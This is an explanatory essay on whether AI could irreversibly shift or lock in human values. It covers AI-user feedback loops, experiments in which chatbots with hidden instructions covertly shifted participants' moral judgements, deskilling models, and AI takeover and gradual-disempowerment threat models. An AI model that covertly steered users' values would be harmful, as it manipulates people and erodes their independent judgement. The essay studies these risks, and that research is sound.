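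A general sense that morals are declining is no better as a warning. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 questions that pollsters had asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most people said that morality had declined, and they were about as likely to say so at the start of the period as at the end. In one of their own experiments, 387 participants rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were at different dates, on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.27 for 2021, 4.96 for the year the participant turned twenty and 5.13 for the year the participant was born. Participants saw no decline over the forty years before their birth. Because this sense of decline has been common since at least 1949, and people date the decline from roughly their own birth, it can't show when a threshold is near.

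Mastroianni and Gilbert call the belief in moral decline an illusion because people's reports of how others currently behave have hardly changed. Across 107 survey questions, the year of the survey explained on average less than 0.3% of the variance in answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* objects that most of these series cover only about 2000 to 2015, and suggests that "variance explained" makes large changes look small. It does, because people disagree so much within any one year. The share of Americans who find other people trustworthy fell from about 45% to about 30% over some fifty years, yet the year explains only 0.8% of the variance in answers to that question.

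Astral Codex Ten suggests that each generation sees a decline because it judges by the standards it grew up with. Someone born in 1940 may have learned that morality meant going to church and staying chaste until marriage. By 2020, church membership had fallen from 75% to 50% and the rate of premarital sex had risen from 20% to 75%, which is a real decline by the standards of 1940. If this explanation is right, older people do notice that values have changed, but their objection is lost when they die, and their grandchildren measure change from a later starting point. The explanation fits the finding about birth years well. It does less to explain why people also think that others have become less kind and honest, since most generations have valued kindness and honesty.

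### The way back can close before anything visible happens

Even someone who measures a change accurately may be waiting for the wrong event. Daniel Kokotajlo makes this argument in *The date of AI Takeover* about people who plan their careers around when AI systems might take over the world. He says the date that matters to them is when they can no longer significantly reduce the risk, which could come years before any AI system holds political power.

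In one of his scenarios, a dangerous system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and other developers will soon release their own versions. In another, weaker systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. This scenario is the closest of the three to a change in values, because people have lost the shared judgement they would need to see the problem.

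Kokotajlo adds that influence may decline over several years, and may already be declining. In that case, there is no single point of no return. When a change becomes irreversible also depends on who is trying to reverse it and how. By the spring of 1959, Ithaca's commuters probably could not have saved their railway by buying more tickets, but a state legislature might still have saved it with a subsidy.

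The hysteresis model gives an idea of how long the gap can be. When outside support, *r*, falls from −0.38 to −0.39, it crosses the threshold, and the custom's strength takes about 25 units of time to fall from 0.63 to zero. (A healthy custom recovers from most of a small disturbance in one unit.) A government that can restore *r* to 0 has those 25 units to act, but one that can only return it to −0.38 has about 16, because it must act before the custom's strength falls to 0.52. By then the custom has lost only about a sixth of its strength, and most people would say it was still in fair health.

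### If later people approve, what was lost?

If a change is complete and nobody can reverse it, but the people living with it are glad, it is not obvious that anything has gone wrong.

Americans' growing acceptance of interracial marriage may have been moral progress. Many who disapproved of such marriages in 1990 later changed their minds, and others died and left behind children who did not share their view. If the old disapproval were enough to condemn the change, the same reasoning would condemn every improvement that ever overcame a prejudice. Earlier people have no special authority, since they too got their standards from changes they did not choose.

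Some researchers who study how AI should serve people whose preferences change give weight to how those people judge events afterwards. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a standard of "reflective endorsement", the degree to which a person supports a course of events when judging it by the preferences they hold at the end. A good reason for using later preferences is that people often regret getting what they wanted in the moment, and come to value things that felt like a sacrifice at the time.

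But the standard doesn't help when each outcome produces its own supporters. For example, two towns might be alike in 1920, but then one rebuilds itself around the car while the other keeps its streets for walking and trams. A century later, most residents of each town might prefer their own arrangement. Both histories would then meet the standard, so no one in 1920 could have used it to choose between them.

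*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes two ways preferences can change. People may learn more about what they wanted all along, which makes their later preferences better informed. Or their values may really change, in which case the later preferences are not more informed or rational than the earlier ones in any sense. This is a reason not to trust later people's judgment automatically, but it doesn't give earlier people's judgment more authority. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that the right objective for an AI depends on what welfare means for a self that changes, and on which changes in values are legitimate. Philosophers have not settled either question.

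People's approval of a change may be weak evidence that it was good, because bad changes can reshape people's standards too. Suppose an observer initially thinks a change is as likely to be bad as good, and that 95% of good changes and 90% of bad ones eventually win approval. Learning that people approve then raises the chance that the change was good from 50% to only 51%. If people can still compare the alternatives and argue about them, and only 40% of bad changes win approval under those conditions, the same approval raises the chance to 70%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that approval is stronger evidence when people could easily have withheld it.

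The philosopher Jon Elster made a related point with Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes are sour after failing to reach them. The fox's contentment is real, but it doesn't show that the grapes are sour. Likewise, when people say they do not miss something, the reason may be only that they cannot have it.

One useful test of a change in values is whether the people who approved of it still knew about the alternatives and could argue for them without being punished. Acceptance of interracial marriage does well on this test. Its opponents had made their case for generations, in courts, churches and legislatures, and anyone can still read it. Acceptance of the car does less well because, although Americans are free to argue for walkable streets and can read about cities that have them, many have never lived in one. Silence alone proves little either way, since people may hide what they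 think.

Another test is whether the process that changed people's minds would have worked just as well in the opposite direction. Someone who drops a prejudice because the predicted harms never came would have responded differently to different evidence, whereas someone who approves of whatever they grew up with would have approved of the opposite too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies shifts in the moral judgements people give to AI developers, also concludes that telling legitimate changes from illegitimate ones requires understanding the mechanism behind them. Asking people why they changed their minds is not enough, because they may not know. In some chatbot experiments, participants did not notice the influence on their own opinions.

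The opinions of people who have lived under both arrangements deserve extra weight, though they are not neutral either. Someone who left a walking town for a driving town may have moved because they already liked cars, and Mastroianni and Gilbert's participants thought well of the years around their own birth. It also matters whether the people harmed by an arrangement approve of it.

An observer who applies these tests too late may mistake a good change for a bad one. Few people today could make a strong case for duelling, but that does not suggest that giving it up was a mistake, because its defenders argued for it at length while people still duelled, and they lost. By contrast, if a tradition disappears before anyone has asked its members to explain it, the people who later approve of its disappearance will never have heard the case for keeping it.

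## Whether AI systems shift their users' values for good

When someone asks a chatbot whether to take a better-paid job in another city, away from a partner, the answer will usually look balanced, but it has to put some considerations first and give some more space than others. If the answers emphasize the career slightly more than the relationship in millions of similar conversations, a society could come to care more about careers without anyone having argued that it should.

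The chatbot's developer may then use those conversations, and users' ratings of the answers, to train the next version. The new system would learn its values partly from people whom the old one had influenced. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, distinguish this loop from *model collapse*, in which language models deteriorate because they are trained on text that other models wrote. Developers can guard against model collapse by filtering out machine-written text, but this does not break the loop through people, because people did write the text that remains, though perhaps after years of taking a chatbot's advice.

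Reports about AI use may provide a second route, because what journalists and companies write about today's users may affect how later models treat everyone. In *Social Priors* (2026), researchers trained models on documents that gave contrasting descriptions of the people who use AI. The descriptions changed how much the models trusted and cooperated with others, including others the documents never described.

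Such a loop could still be harmless. If each cycle passes on only part of the original influence, the influence dies away. The loop becomes dangerous if each cycle passes on more than the one before.

### When the loop amplifies itself

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) work out the dividing line with a mathematical model. One AI and *N* − 1 users estimate the same unknown number. In every round, they take noisy measurements of it. The users tell the AI what they believe, and the AI combines their beliefs and announces the result to everyone. Each belief has a level of confidence (its precision, or one divided by its variance), and more confident beliefs count for more when combined.

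Two trust weights control the process. The AI multiplies the confidence that each user reports by λ₁, and each user multiplies the confidence that the AI announces by λ₂. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and a weight of 1 means taking it at full strength. In each round:

- A user's new confidence = confidence from the user's own measurements + λ₂ × the AI's previous confidence
- The AI's new confidence = confidence from its own measurements + λ₁ × the sum of the users' previous confidence

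Suppose the users together hold one unit of confidence. The AI takes in λ₁ of it and passes λ₁λ₂ back to each user, so the users together get back (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs are certain to converge on the truth if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, and have zero probability of doing so if it is more than 1. The table shows what happens with 100 users when the trust weights λ₁ and λ₂ are equal.

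| Each trust weight | (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ | What remains of one unit of confidence after 25 round trips | Where beliefs settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.005 | On the truth |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1 | On the truth, with too much confidence |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 117 | On an error |

A small increase in trust, from 0.09 to 0.11, therefore changes the outcome completely. No user would notice crossing the threshold, because each still gives the AI's opinion only about a tenth of its stated weight.

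The proof does not establish how large the error is, and in this example it would usually be small. When the product is 1.21, the final belief depends mostly on the first twenty or so rounds. If the users' measurement errors are independent, averaging twenty or so rounds of measurements from 100 people would typically leave an error 2% or 3% as large as that of a single measurement. The error would be much larger if something had misled most users in the same way at the start. The more serious problem is that later evidence cannot correct the error. New measurements arrive at a steady rate while confidence in the old belief grows exponentially, so if the true number changed after a few dozen rounds, the users' beliefs would hardly change.

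The result depends on users counting the same evidence twice. Each user treats the AI as an independent source, although its opinion is partly based on the user's own. The AI makes the same mistake about its users. Many people probably think of a chatbot as a neutral third party, but those who know that it learned from people like them might give its agreement less weight. The users in the model also never talk to one another.

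Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each person's opinion less weight as a group grows, so a tiny amount of trust may not be enough even with millions of users. If the AI averaged the beliefs of its 100 users, λ₁ would be 1/100 and the product would equal λ₂. The loop would then amplify itself only if users trusted the AI's belief more than their own, no matter how many users there were.

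The model also concerns beliefs about a fact rather than a value. Below the threshold, beliefs converge on the truth because everyone keeps measuring it, but nobody can measure how much a career should matter compared with a relationship. People do learn from living by their values, as when someone finds that years of putting work first have left them lonely. But this evidence arrives slowly and is hard to interpret, so the convergence may not carry over to values. The risk of lock-in above the threshold carries over more easily, since people can become surer of a value because an AI keeps repeating it, while the AI repeats it because people hold it.

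### Simulations and chat logs

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. One of the four topics was whether the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, another copy of the model read all the opinions and announced a combined view, and the simulated people revised their own. On all four topics, opinions ended up bunched near one extreme. In the Ginsburg run, opinions began in two camps averaging about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9.

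The simulation shows that the loop can affect opinions as well as numbers, but it gives little evidence of how strong the loop is among real people. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence from outside. Copies of one language model may also be unusually susceptible to each other's arguments.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. They used language models to identify the ideas in each conversation, including those about morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were.

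Over the year, the diversity of value-laden ideas fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. A loop that narrows people's thinking should have reduced diversity in both groups, unless something else was increasing it. The researchers also examined the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of one of these models. On their main measure, the trend in diversity bent downward each time, although some other measures gave weaker or contrary results.

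They also followed the most active 1% of users individually, to check that the trend did not come from different people joining the site. Version changes were associated with lower diversity in all six of these tests, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07). Because the tests used overlapping data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

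The loop would produce these findings, but other causes could too. A new version may be better at certain tasks and attract more questions about them. The range of subjects someone raises with a chatbot is also a poor measure of the range of values they hold. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. Newer models have since replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and nobody has shown the same pattern in them.

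### Three experiments on how long a shift lasts

Experiments can show whether an AI caused a change in someone's values, which chat logs cannot. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports one of three such experiments published that year. In it, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, and talked to a chatbot for five minutes after each rating. For four of the acts, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue for a milder judgement if the participant's rating was above the midpoint of the nine-point scale, and for a harsher one if it was below. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

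The chatbot's arguments shifted participants' ratings in both directions, and the shifts were still there two weeks later, when 47 participants rated the same acts again. Participants had found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that they had not noticed the chatbots' different purposes. But part of the later change may not have come from persuasion, because high ratings of acts that the chatbot had never discussed also fell over the two weeks, as extreme answers often do when people answer a second time. The chatbot also briefly changed how severely participants wanted to punish wrongdoers, but on the overall measure that effect had disappeared by the follow-up.

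*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI system can shift people's general approach to moral questions. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules, such as never intentionally harming an innocent person, and another to reason from consequences. A group of 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them a week later with one of the two versions, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Each version moved people towards its own way of reasoning. The difference between the groups shrank over the next two weeks but did not disappear.

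In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues gave 274 Americans the same dilemmas and then asked them about 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and restrictions on owning guns. Talking to the rule-based version strengthened people's attachment to moral rules, which was associated with less support for almost all the policies, though nobody had discussed them. The consequence-based version had no such effect. The influence can therefore extend to issues that people haven't discussed, but the researchers measured this only in the same session.

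*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) studied a more ordinary use of chatbots than asking to be converted to a moral theory. In the study, 200 Americans wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as choosing between a better job and a partner's preferred city. Three-quarters of the participants first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written text that set out the considerations.

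All three assistants moved people towards personal interests, mainly towards values such as achievement and power. The shift was as large as those psychologists have produced by deliberately trying to change people's values. But when participants wrote about a new dilemma without AI a few minutes later, they no longer differed noticeably from the control group. About a third of the narrowing between the groups came from the control group drifting in the same direction. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text, so the extra time spent thinking may have caused some of the original shift.

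| Experiment | What the AI did | Effect straight afterwards | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Argued for a milder or harsher view of particular acts | Ratings argued downwards fell from 7.48 to 6.98; those argued upwards rose from 3.19 to 4.44 | 6.81 and 4.67 after two weeks |
| Lyu and colleagues | Reasoned from rules or from consequences | Groups 0.90 standard deviations apart on rules, 0.98 on consequences | 0.53 and 0.73 after two weeks |
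| Rahman and colleagues | Helped people think, without recommending anything | 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations towards personal interests | Close to zero by the next task |

The difference may arise because persuasion lasts and neutral help does not, but the experiments also measured different things. Teng and Lyu tested people on the same cases that the AI had discussed with them, so participants could have remembered an argument or their own last answer. Rahman gave people a new dilemma and new questions. The lasting effects may therefore be changes of mind about particular cases, without much change in people's general priorities. To separate these explanations, researchers could have a persuasive chatbot discuss one set of cases with people and test them on a different set two weeks later.

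None of the three experiments tested whether a shift in values could be reversed, so none shows that such a shift is irreversible. Teng's results suggest that reversal might be easy, since the same five-minute method made the same people harsher about some acts and more lenient about others. Two weeks is also a short time to judge permanence. If the differences Lyu found kept shrinking at the same rate, the difference on rules would halve about every 18 days and the one on consequences about every 33 days, and both would be negligible within a year. But two measurements cannot show whether the rate stays the same, and some of the influence might never fade.

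Real users also keep going back. Suppose that someone has one such conversation every two weeks, that each has the same effect on their values, and that 59% to 74% of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. The shift would level off at between 2.4 and 3.9 times the effect of a single conversation. It would then look permanent when measured, but it would fade if the conversations stopped, unless something else sustained it. People might copy one another's new values, as in the hysteresis model, lose the skill of thinking such questions through alone, or learn from a new AI that had learned from them.

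### Whether developers can undo the shift

Developers can break the loop by changing what their models value, and they can do this faster than any society can revise its own moral code. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, the document that describes how the company wants the model to behave and that it uses in training. The old version was a list of separate principles, while the new one mostly explains the reasons for acting in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. It also tells Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, on the grounds that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

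This is good evidence that the models' own values are not locked in. It is weaker evidence about their users, who do not revert to their old opinions when a company updates a model. A developer also has to want to change the model and, as with American streets, the people who could reverse a shift may no longer want to. If users have come to share a model's values, they may give a rewritten model lower ratings, and a company that relies on those ratings will be inclined to change it back. The staff who decide what counts as an improvement probably use the models too, so their values may have shifted as well.

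Individual users face a smaller version of this problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes an assistant closely fitted to a person's past preferences. The person trusts it because it fits, uses it more, and so stays tied to the preferences it first learned. People can override such an assistant at any time, but they may stop noticing when they should.

Rewriting one model would matter less if every other model still taught the same values. Several studies suggest that today's models are alike in some respects:

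- Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit to models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google. All three favoured exploration and growth over kindness and connection.
- *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares leading models with people who answered the World Values Survey. Most of the models came closest to a set of values that only 10.5% of those people held.
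- Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 models in six languages. The most accurate one reasoned mainly from consequences in five of them, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and mainly from duties only in Hindi.

Chen's and Rahman's findings fit together well, since models that favour growth over connection might be expected to move people towards personal interests. But the two teams used different models and measures, and neither showed that this tendency in models causes the shift in people.

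Other results make the similarity look less alarming. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) had ten leading models choose among values in 3,000 dilemmas, and found a correlation of at least 0.99 between any two models, but also a correlation of 0.99 between the models and a group of 47 people. These figures compare how often each adviser favoured each of ten broad values overall, so two advisers could disagree about many dilemmas and still score close to 1. The values that models professed in a questionnaire also predicted their choices poorly (a correlation of 0.32), as they did for people (0.41), so a model that professes unusual values may give fairly ordinary advice. Farid and colleagues also found that models' verdicts varied considerably between languages, even though their reasoning was similar.

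Models could also grow apart. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) draw on an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude. To test the possible effects of this sorting, they trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, with one model in each pair receiving it from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican one. The two then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the starting model.

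In a smaller test with a single model, Törnberg and colleagues gradually mixed the two streams of feedback. The two copies of the model disagreed on 32% of questions when the streams were separate, but on only 4% when both learned from the whole population. Developers therefore have some choice between two risks. Pooling everyone's feedback preserves common ground but puts everyone in the same feedback loop. Separate feedback preserves more variety across society, but each group may hear its own views repeated back with growing confidence. Separate loops are probably less dangerous for keeping future changes in values possible, because people in one group can still see that others live by different values. That advantage would disappear if the groups stopped listening to one another.

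The audiences in this experiment were probably far more one-sided than real ones, and the models were small, but the results show that feedback from users can change a model's values. The three experiments on people show that models can also change users' values. Nobody has yet followed this loop through a full cycle among real people, so it is unknown how much influence remains after each pass. The evidence supports concern that the loop could become self-sustaining, but it does not show that this has already happened.

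### What would show trouble first

Qiu and colleagues propose a loss of diversity as an early sign, because opinions in their simulations became more alike before they settled. But people can all move in the same direction without becoming more alike. In Rahman's experiment, participants moved towards personal interests, yet the researchers found no sign that their rankings of values or their advice became more similar. Tracking only diversity would have missed this shift. Researchers therefore also need to track people's average values, which would probably change before diversity does.

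The most useful measurements would come from having people answer new questions without an AI's help, some time after they last used one. If heavy users' answers moved steadily towards the values their usual model tends to express, while those of otherwise similar light users did not, the influence would be lasting longer than it did in Rahman's experiment. It would be more serious if light users' answers began to move in the same direction, because that would suggest people were passing the new values on to one another, and the change might then continue even if the models were rewritten.

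Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno list conditions that would make advice more uniform, including few AI providers, similar answers across models and a strong tendency to act on what the AI recommends. They also warn that there is not yet enough evidence to say how often people let an AI's answer replace their own judgement in important decisions. The tendency to defer to AI is especially important because it corresponds roughly to λ₂ in the mathematical model, and small changes in λ₂ can have large effects near the threshold. Surveys of how many people use AI do not measure this tendency, since someone may consult a chatbot every day and usually ignore its advice.

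To tell whether AI systems have shifted their users' values, researchers need a record of what people thought before most of them used AI, and a group of people who still rarely use it. Both become harder to find each year. Without them, researchers could measure change only from a baseline that had already shifted.

Companies that run chatbots could test for irreversibility more directly. When a company changes its model's values, it could give the new version to a randomly chosen group of consenting users some months before everyone else, and ask both groups the same questions about their values. It could later return some of the first group to the old version. If these users' answers shifted with the new model and then shifted back, the model's influence would be real but reversible. If the shift persisted, restoring the old model would not be enough to undo it.

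## Depending on AI systems and infrastructure that are hard to withdraw

AI could also lock in a society's values without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a hospital's software ranks patients for surgery partly by cost. The doctors may think this is wrong but still follow the ranking, because nobody on the staff can rank patients without the software any more.

### Values built into things

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in a 1980 essay, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", that built things can determine who gets what as firmly as laws do. His best-known example was the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Relying on a biography of Robert Moses, the official who built them, Winner wrote that Moses kept them low so that buses could not pass underneath, which kept poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly travelled by bus, away from the public beach.

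The sociologist Bernward Joerges replied in 1999 that the law already banned buses from parkways and that other roads led to the beach. In 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella measured the bridges and found that those on Moses's Southern State Parkway were on average more than a foot lower than bridges on similar roads nearby. His measurements fit the story about Moses but cannot prove Moses's motive. The motive also matters little to whether the exclusion could be reversed. A legislature could have lifted the ban on buses quickly, but tall buses still would not have fit under the bridges.

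In another of Winner's examples, researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvesting machine that paid off only on large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner did not think anyone had plotted against small farmers. Anyone who later wanted to bring back small farms would have had to find new growers as well as replace the machine.

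### When a system is legal to switch off but impossible to do without

In May 2021 criminals disabled the computers of Ireland's public health service. Staff went back to pen and paper, and restoring nearly all the software took about four months. Care suffered badly but did not stop, presumably because enough people still knew how to run a ward without a computer.

The ability to work without AI can disappear for ordinary reasons. Skills fade when people stop using them, managers cut posts that look redundant, and nobody updates the emergency manual. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the loss can start before AI can do the work well, because people avoid training for work they expect machines to take over. *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress* (Kim, Lee and colleagues) warns that such dependence leaves countries exposed if a service fails or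 a foreign government cuts it off.

An organization can depend on a system and still change the values built into it. For example, a hospital that relies on software to rank patients could keep the software and ask the supplier to remove cost from the ranking. Its doctors are stuck with the current ranking only if the supplier refuses, every rival product ranks patients the same way, and the staff cannot rank patients themselves.

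### Two models of lost skill

Two papers from 2026 use mathematical models to study when dependence on AI becomes permanent. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) tracks human capability, *H*, and the share of tasks people delegate to AI, *D*, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they still do, and learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number ε lets them relearn even after losing all their skill. They forget the skills behind the tasks they delegate. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI's capability, *K*, exceeds their own, and when others are delegating too. The remaining letters set the speed of each effect.

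Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with some random variation and an AI that was unavailable 5% of the time.

| AI capability (*K*) | Average human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

A small improvement in AI therefore destroys most human skill once *K* passes about 0.85. Under other settings, the drop came between 0.82 and 0.92. Where it occurs probably also depends on the simulated people's starting capability, which was about 0.8. Without the random variation, a society that delegates nothing and keeps its full skill stays stable until *K* reaches 1.

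Park and colleagues use exam and coding scores to put GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 in April 2025, which would mean we have already passed the threshold. But they call the threshold a hypothesis, because the existing data are about how fast skills fade, not whether a threshold exists.

The paper also claims that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover, but its equation does not support this. If α and β are both 0.05 and ε is 0.01, full delegation reduces capability from 0.5 to 0.01 in 78 units of time. If people then stop using AI completely, capability returns to 0.5 in another 78 units. People in this model stay dependent because anyone who has lost the skill has every reason to keep delegating while a better AI is available.

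Compulsory practice helps, but less than the paper's summary suggests. When *K* is 0.9, doing 20% of tasks without AI raises final capability from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues report this as a 92% increase, but 0.31 is still less than a third of full capability. Doing 40% of tasks without AI raises final capability to 0.53.

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, studies the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, *z*. People maintain it through exploratory work, *s*, such as diagnosing faults and trying alternatives. AI assistance, *a*, replaces some of that work. With the paper's example numbers, the model is:

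s = 0.85 − 0.6a

dz/dt = 4s z²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z

Without AI, capacity settles at 0.95. At *a* = 0.5, it settles at 0.71. If *a* is above about 0.58, capacity falls towards zero whatever its starting level.

If AI use then drops to zero, capacity recovers only if it is still above about 0.05. Below that level, it keeps shrinking. In this model, temporary heavy use can therefore cause a permanent loss, but only after it has destroyed about 95% of the capacity. If capacity would halve every year without any exploratory work, it would take roughly seven years at the maximum level of assistance to fall that low. Battu uses these numbers as an illustration and did not fit them to data.

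The two models predict different outcomes when the AI goes away because Battu's squares *z*. The square makes rebuilding disproportionately hard when little capacity is left, as when an organisation has lost its experienced teachers and routines. Without the square, any remaining capacity would eventually grow back, as it does in Park and colleagues' model. The version without the square may be closer to how one person relearns a skill, while Battu's may be closer to what happens in a profession that has lost its last teachers.

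In the 2000s, the US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars. It resumed in the 2010s, partly because an enemy might jam satellite signals. The Navy recovered the skill fairly easily, but it could draw on the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it. If every academy had dropped the subject for fifty years, the Navy would have had to relearn it from books.

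### What experiments and clinics have found

The direct evidence is more limited than the modelling. In one experiment that Park and colleagues use, students who practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower than others on exams without it. The effect disappeared with a version that gave hints instead of answers. This supports Battu's point that an assistant designed to ask for the user's own diagnosis first could build capacity instead of eroding it.

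*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors' skill declines. In that 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI to help spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

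The drop is large enough to matter to patients (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points), but the AI may not have caused all of it. The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to either, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the drop.

Nobody measured whether detection rates would recover without AI. The Hospitalist reported that the centres kept using AI for some patients and not for others, so there was no period in which doctors worked entirely without it. The study therefore cannot show whether doctors lost skill or slipped into a habit of relaxed attention that might disappear in a week. If detection rates roughly track capacity, a fall of a fifth is also far smaller than the 95% loss that becomes permanent in Battu's example.

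Other studies of colonoscopy suggest the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings "a reassuring signal". *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better. Both effects could be real, since a beginner may learn what to look for when software marks it on the screen, while an expert who already knows may look less carefully.

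### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry from skills to power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures broadly serve people because people steer them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people's work to run. That need gives some influence even to people who have no vote. A dictator, for example, needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and the soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd.

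AI could remove the influence people have through their work while leaving their formal right to vote in place. Suppose taxes on wages supply 60% of a government's revenue, so a strike by half the workforce cuts revenue by 30%. If AI takes over most work and taxes on wages supply only 6%, a strike by half the remaining workforce cuts revenue by 3%. Officials would then have less to fear from ignoring an election result.

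Dependence on AI could affect values through culture. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this limit would weaken if AI systems could write, spread and refine ideas without healthy human followers.

One institution may also fail to compensate for another. If people lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The economy could also grow quickly while people lost influence over it, so they might not feel the pain that usually prompts a correction.

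Their main historical evidence is the *rentier state*, a state funded by oil or similar income, which can therefore neglect its citizens. Norway is an obvious counterexample, since it was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969 and has remained one. Institutions can evidently outlast some of the pressures that created them. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so it does not show what would happen if a state needed none of these.

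### Objections, and the debate in late 2026

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that people would still own companies and land after wages had disappeared, and that AI could invest on their behalf. A few owners would then become extremely powerful. These owners would lose control only if the AI were *misaligned*, meaning it did not do what they wanted. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

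This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose power. It is less reassuring about irreversible changes in values, because most people would still have lost the means to reverse them. Ownership is also only as secure as the state that enforces it, and someone who loses their savings cannot earn them back if nobody pays wages.

The same notes suggest waiting, because a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond with better tools, perhaps including AI. This is an advantage over a sudden takeover, but only if people still have leverage when the evidence becomes clear. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* adds that specialists often expect some other institution to step in. Economists, for example, may look to the state, even as the state's own dependence on people weakens.

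Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and he expects serious conflict well before they become irrelevant. British history gives him some support, since people noticed the monarchy losing power even though it kept its titles, and Charles I fought a civil war over the loss. In the urn model, each step towards AI may add balls of the opposite colour. But resistance can fail, and strikes and boycotts can achieve less as AI does more of the work.

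By October 2026, CBS News had covered the idea in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. Some writers who doubt a sudden takeover also worry about slower harm. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, thinks that AI agents are still too unreliable to seize control. He expects that making them reliable will usually mean rebuilding human work around them, and this rebuilding worries him most. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) proposes an intermediate stage, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' output expresses values that their human members would not have chosen.

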